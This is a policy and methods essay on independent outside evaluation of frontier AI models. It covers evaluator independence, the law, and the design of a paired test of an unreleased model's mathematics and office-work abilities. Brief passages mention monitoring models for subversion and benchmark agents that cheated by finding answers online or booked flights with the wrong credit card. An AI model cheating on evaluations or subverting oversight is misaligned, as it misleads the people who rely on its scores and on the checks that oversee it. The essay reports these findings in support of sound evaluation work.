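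Von Arx's criticism matters most for investigations of how OpenAI works, where an employee may know about a problem that appears in no document. A tester measuring how well a model does office tasks could do without Slack. Apollo already has most of what that testing requires, since OpenAI has promised to give it selected unreleased models and checkpoints, along with the tools and computing power for independent tests. The selection may or may not include the mathematical model. None of the four evaluators has the job of measuring how well a model does ordinary work.

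Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This method could be extended to OpenAI's claim that its mathematical model is "significantly more capable" than Astra. That claim is too vague to test as it stands, but OpenAI could restate it as a claim that the model completes more office tasks than Astra under the same conditions.

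### Standards for independence and access

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and no significant other business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
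2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach them.
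5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees doing comparable work.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR nearly meets the fifth condition, while OpenAI's terms for Transluce and Apollo clearly fall short. Approval rights over first-level reports conflict with the first condition. Anthropic defends these rights by saying they help new evaluators learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship.

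Anthropic's first named evaluator, Faculty, also raises a question of independence. Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The first condition seems to rule out this kind of commercial tie, although the tie doesn't show that Faculty's findings will be biased.

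The third condition allows redactions to protect trade secrets, so a company could comply with it and still remove most of the evidence, as Anthropic did in November. The forum has also defined more detailed terms in a standard called AEF-1, which METR used for its spring report on four companies.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter on the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and alignment. These are sensible priorities for preventing another Hugging Face attack, but they would reveal a gap between specialised benchmark results and general agentic performance only by accident, for example if an evaluator examining permissions noticed that an agent often failed at the work it had permission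 to do.

### Who pays

Commercial auditors normally charge the company they examine, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. METR says it is funded by donations, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It also accepts free model access and computing from AI companies, so it is not fully independent of them.

First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked the mathematicians who supplied problems not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. This guards against leaks and conflicts of interest. Others can check the result for bias using the published logs and referee reports.

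Smaller research groups may be unable to afford enough runs even of a released model. Grants and computing credits can help, and the Simons Foundation has a fund for mathematicians. But such funds don't answer AGMAI's objection to private testing unless a developer agrees to include unreleased models, which aren't for sale. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), mathematicians who met at Harvard in October called for lasting partnerships with industry, guided by the mathematics community.

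### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who probes a model for faults may break the developer's terms of use, even with good intentions. The developer could then close the researcher's account or sue. A safe harbour is the developer's promise not to do either if the researcher follows stated rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first.

Invited testers' contracts may forbid them to publish. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar evaluators from including confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. A safe harbour for hostile-looking prompts would not help a tester who wants to publish a low score that the developer considers confidential. The tester and the developer have to agree before testing begins that the contract permits publication of the score.

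Employees who help testers may need protection too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator who depends on interviews may learn less than the formal terms suggest.

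### Security, cost and delay

Developers object to giving outside testers more access mainly because secrets could leak. Measures under discussion include having employees watch testers at work and barring testers embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make it harder to use the same testers to compare companies' models.

Testers reply that they already handle secrets carefully. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds the most sensitive level from most of its own staff. GovAI argues that embedding can improve security because it gives testers deeper access under stronger controls. The worry is still reasonable, because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

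An early complaint about outside testing was the amount of work it required from developers. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter on the 2024 LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who appeared to have inside knowledge of the work, explained that engineers had to keep the model running for METR, with proper access control, while they were rebuilding the system it ran on.

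One proposal in the same discussion is that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. The company is already maintaining the model for its own staff by then, so one more user should add little work. The rule is less convincing for tests that need thousands of agents, but a test of office work doesn't need that many.

Delay is mainly a problem when testing starts just before a release. An embedded evaluator can test earlier checkpoints first, then repeat at least some of the tasks on the final version.

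### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to test. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Providers can do this themselves. Under Article 92, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model.

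The Act's Code of Practice goes further by committing signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to use independent external evaluators as well as their own, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also provides for free access for outside researchers to models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and for a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

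These duties largely depend on a model reaching the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, which explains how to read the Act, says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI probably has no duty to test its mathematical model if it uses the model only for research. This is less clear if it also uses the model to build products that it sells in Europe.

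California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any.

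New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach of published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit may be limited to whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which an auditor can check without testing the model.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. CNBC reports that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI describes its commitments under the accord as independent assessments of its safety controls, and says that its agreements with the four evaluators support those commitments.

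The rules target rare, severe harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A mistake such as an agent paying an invoice twice falls far below that threshold, so a developer could meet all these requirements without letting anyone outside the company find out how often its model makes such mistakes.

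## How an outside test of the gap could be run

If OpenAI gave an outside tester a few weeks' access to the model that produced the mathematical results, the tester could check whether the model's lead over GPT-6 Astra in mathematics comes with a similar lead in office work. The design below is an illustration, and its scores are invented.

### The comparison

Both models attempt the same new tasks, one set of mathematical problems and one set of jobs in simulated offices, such as arranging a visit, paying invoices and keeping a calendar in order. In the main run, both work as single agents in the same harness, with the same limits on time and text. A second run uses whichever harness OpenAI prefers, because the choice of harness can change scores a lot. Anyone with access to Astra can later repeat its half of the comparison.

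Before the first run, the tester fixes:

- the checkpoint, which OpenAI keeps unchanged until the test is over
- the mix of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the models' settings
- the scoring rules, including how to count refusals, crashes and cheating
- which harness gives the main result
- the smallest lead that would matter, here 10 percentage points.

The mix of tasks can decide the result. In OpenAI's internal figures, for example, agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but at 25% of one kind of coding task. If a test were 70% monitoring tasks and 30% coding tasks of that kind, the overall success rate would be about 63%. With the reverse mix, it would be about 41%. A tester who chose the mix after seeing the results could produce either figure.

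The checkpoint also has to stay the same throughout the test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some companies replace a model without changing its name or telling users. A tester who can only send requests can repeat a few tasks at the end to check for a large change, but has to rely on OpenAI's word that there were no smaller ones.

### How many tasks

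Because both models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree show which model is better. Let d be the share of tasks that exactly one model passes, and δ the lead the tester wants to detect. The number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a lead where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a lead of size δ if there is one.

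Suppose the unreleased model alone passes 20% of the tasks and Astra alone passes 10%. Then d is 0.30, δ is 0.10 and

n = (1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √0.29)² / 0.01 ≈ 233

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 228 tasks. If the models disagreed on 40% of tasks, the test would need about 312 tasks. Detecting a 5-point lead at the original 30% disagreement would take about 940.

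Treating the scores as two separate samples would waste information. If the models passed 60% and 50% of the tasks, this unpaired method would require about 385 tasks for each model. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired method typically needed less than half as many tasks. Users can also get the wrong sample size from common calculators. In one of Kotawala's examples, applying a natural-looking correction for pairing gave 515 tasks instead of 1,028 with three of five tools.

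The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If 240 tasks come from 12 simulated offices, a model that misunderstands one office's booking system may fail many of the 20 tasks there. The required number of tasks grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of tasks per office and r is the correlation between results in the same office. Even a correlation of 0.05 would nearly double the requirement (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95). It is therefore better to build many small offices than a few large ones.

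### What repeated attempts add

Miller gives a formula that separates luck on individual attempts from lasting differences between the models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. The σ² terms measure how much each model's results vary between attempts at the same task, and ω² measures how much the models' true difference varies from task to task. More attempts reduce the σ² terms but leave ω² unchanged.

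In the example, the total variance with one attempt is 0.29. Suppose 0.09 of it is ω² and each model's luck contributes 0.10. The requirements are then:

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Total runs for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 456 |
| 2 | 149 | 596 |
| 5 | 102 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 87 | 1,740 |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. This makes sense when tasks are expensive to write and the model is cheap to run. The tester must average the attempts at each task before combining results across tasks, because five attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of five tasks.

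An employer also needs to know how often a model succeeds on every attempt at a task, which requires running tasks more than once. One compromise is to run all 233 tasks once and a random 50 of them five times. Miller advises against making a model less random to get steadier results, because this changes its behaviour and can distort the score.

### Measuring the lead in mathematics

Neither of the FrontierMath tests described earlier would work, because Astra is near the ceiling of Tier 4 and near zero on the Erdős problems. The tester needs perhaps 100 new problems of intermediate difficulty, with answers a program can check. The tester should estimate their difficulty with other models, because keeping only the problems Astra had failed would make the unreleased model look better even if the two were equally good.

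Suppose the tester also runs GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, and gets these results:

| Model | Mathematics | Office work |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 50% |

The unreleased model leads Astra by 30 points in mathematics and 2 in office work. But a point may be harder to gain on one test than on the other. Astra's own lead over Sol can serve as a common unit:

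relative lead = (unreleased model − Astra) / (Astra − Sol)

In mathematics this ratio is 30/15 = 2, so the unreleased model improved on Astra by twice as much as Astra improved on Sol. In office work the ratio is 2/10 = 0.2, so it improved on Astra by only a fifth as much as Astra improved on Sol.

These ratios are rough. If Astra and Sol also disagree on 30% of the office tasks, Astra's 10-point lead over Sol has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the unit could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Results from ten or more released models would allow a regression, and the gap would then be the residual defined earlier.

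If no suitable mathematics test exists, the tester can report only that the lead is too large or too small for the available tests to measure. Comparing how much text or time each model needs to solve the same problems may still reveal a difference. Dong and colleagues, for example, found large differences in program speed between models with the same pass rate. But this would be weaker evidence, because a model that solves the same problems faster may not be able to solve harder ones.

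### Reading the four possible results

A result near zero needs to be interpreted as carefully as a large lead. In the example, the 2-point lead in office work has a 95% interval from about −5 to +9 points. That rules out a 10-point lead, the smallest the tester had said would matter, but not a 5-point lead, so it would be too strong to conclude that there is no difference.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets its limits for "no meaningful difference" in advance. It includes a comparison of two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Running Astra against itself would be a useful check here, since a clear "lead" would reveal a fault in the test.

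If both intervals are narrow enough to decide, there are four possible results:

| Mathematics | Office work | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Ahead | The model is more capable in both fields, although the relative leads may still differ |
| Ahead | Not ahead | The mathematical lead does not extend to this kind of office work |
| Not ahead | Ahead | The model has improved mainly as an agent, or the mathematics test can't show its lead |
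| Not ahead | Not ahead | The published results may owe more to computing power and human guidance than to a better model |

A lead in both fields would support OpenAI's claim that the model is more capable than Astra. It wouldn't show that mathematical training caused the improvement in office work, because OpenAI may have trained the model on both.

A lead only in mathematics would be the clearest evidence of a gap, but the tester should first check the results from the second harness. If the model leads in office work there, its ability depends on features that the standard harness lacks, and a customer with those features would benefit from it. The tester should also check whether safeguards blocked ordinary requests.

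The October manuscripts make the last two rows less likely. If the model showed no lead in mathematics, the tester should suspect the checkpoint or the problems before doubting the published proofs. A single agent might also lack an advantage that appears only when thousands work together.

### Who holds the tasks

A fair comparison also requires that OpenAI has not seen the tasks. The history of FrontierMath shows that it can be unclear whether this is the case, even when an independent organisation runs the benchmark.

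Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark. OpenAI owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

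Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. In The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch says the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about it from the start.

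Epoch said in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. It also described the held-out set as a way to verify results independently. On another forum, in *bruce's shortform*, bruce pointed to a post by Epoch's Elliot Glazer saying that this set didn't exist yet. Epoch later clarified that it was still "finalizing" the set.

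Outsiders had no way to check a verbal promise, and the held-out problems could not yet provide an independent test. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or that o3's score was inflated.

A test with only 50 held-out problems could also miss all but a large effect. If a model scored around 60% on both parts, the margin of error on the difference between the 250 known problems and the 50 held-out ones would be about 15 points. OpenAI would also receive the held-out problems, so it could in principle work out solutions and train on those.

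In the illustrative test, the tester writes and owns the tasks, and keeps the graders and reference solutions on its own computers. Before the first run, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the files so that it can later prove it didn't change them. OpenAI agrees in writing not to keep the requests or train on them. After the run, the tester still treats every task as known to OpenAI, because the model has to read a task to attempt it.

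Testers can be more or less financially independent of a developer. Kapoor and colleagues received grants from foundations and research programmes but also accepted free credits from OpenAI to test its models. Testers probably can't avoid such credits when a model isn't for sale. A developer would have much more influence if it also paid the testers' salaries or owned the tasks, and testers should disclose any such arrangement before asking people to contribute tasks.

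### Checking the tasks before the test

A secret task can still be a bad one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, provide a checklist based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier research. It has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
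- **Reporting:** readers get the data, the methods, the uncertainty and the known faults.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven, faults in the grading of seven and weaknesses in the reporting of all ten. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The first agent passed tasks because some customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the grader accepted an empty response as a refusal. On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, weak checks raised scores by 31 percentage points.

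Many such faults in the office test would be caught by running two dummy agents: one that does nothing, which should fail every task, and a script that follows the reference solution, which should pass them all. The checklist also recommends restoring the environment after each run, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and checking parts of the environment that should stay the same, as WorldBench does.

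Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the checklist has no category for faults in the simulated tools, such as a health-record system that reports a change it never made. The tester should therefore call each tool directly and confirm that the calendar, mailbox or accounts really change.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how a recent benchmark applies the checklist. One agent does the work, another scores it on data the first can't access, and a third checks the records for cheating. The benchmark's main omission is a comparison with human researchers. The office test would also benefit from a human comparison, since a 2-point lead means something different if people pass 65% of the tasks than if they pass 99%.

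### Reading the logs and counting the cost

Even careful checks miss faults that appear only when an agent starts working. Kapoor and colleagues found many such faults when they built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs different agents through one evaluation system. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

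They then used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a score alone doesn't distinguish from a harmless failure.

The logs also showed faults in the tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. An agent supplied with TAU-bench (also written τ-bench) had real test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped that agent from their analysis.

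The models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to Astra or its successor, but the logs still need to be read. In the office test, the reviewers should read both models' runs on every task that one model passed and the other failed, about 70 of the 233, because those tasks decide the result. They should also read a random sample of the other runs, since both models may have passed some tasks by cheating. The logs shouldn't reveal which model produced them.

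The test should report the cost of running each agent alongside its score. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons on a web-navigation benchmark, one agent cost $171 to run and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Using more reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

The unreleased model has no public price, so the tester should report how much text the model processed and how long it took. These figures would still be useful if OpenAI later set a price, because prices change quickly and can be a poor guide on their own. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release.

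### The cheapest useful version

Many tasks in a typical test don't distinguish between two models, because both pass or both fail. Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the ranking of agents.

Suppose half of the 233 office tasks are so easy or so hard that the two models always get the same result, so all the disagreements come from the other half. If the tester could remove exactly the uninformative tasks, the models would disagree on 60% of those left and the lead would grow from 10 points to 20. By the sample-size formula, the tester would then need 115 tasks for the same chance of detecting the lead.

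No filter is that precise, and tasks of medium difficulty for older models may be easy for both models in the test. The filtered score would mainly show which model is better, and would no longer estimate how much ordinary office work a model can do.

A tester that already had a private set of tasks, with results from recent models, could run about 120 of them once on each of the two models in a standard harness, for 240 runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Ndzomga found that tasks cost between $0.08 and $32 each, with a median of $3.26, so the runs might cost about $800 at the median and $7,700 at the highest rate. Dong and colleagues' 156 runs on command-line tasks, which included Astra, cost only about $115. Long office tasks could cost much more, and an outside tester can't know the unreleased model's price.

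If the tasks still have to be written, the filter saves less, because the tester has to write more tasks than it will use and try them on other models first. Paying people to write tasks and read logs would probably cost more than the computing.

This cheap version would show only whether the unreleased model is clearly better than Astra at office work. To measure the gap, the tester would also need the mathematics test. Without it, a result of "no better than Astra" would be informative only to readers who accept the October manuscripts as sufficient evidence that the unreleased model is ahead in mathematics.

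### A model that keeps changing

The result would apply only to the checkpoint tested. OpenAI could train the model on office work the following week and close a gap that the tester had measured correctly. Before release, it could also add safeguards that make the model worse at the same tasks.

Testing the released version too would show whether performance had changed, but the tester would need a second set of equally difficult tasks, since OpenAI might have learned from the first. The tester could write twice as many tasks at the start, divide them at random and keep half unused. Running Astra on both halves would show whether they were equally difficult. Even then, the two results would not show what OpenAI had changed in between.

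A later test cannot measure the abilities of an earlier version that no longer exists. At least two versions of the model contributed to the Navier–Stokes work, and only OpenAI knows whether it kept both.
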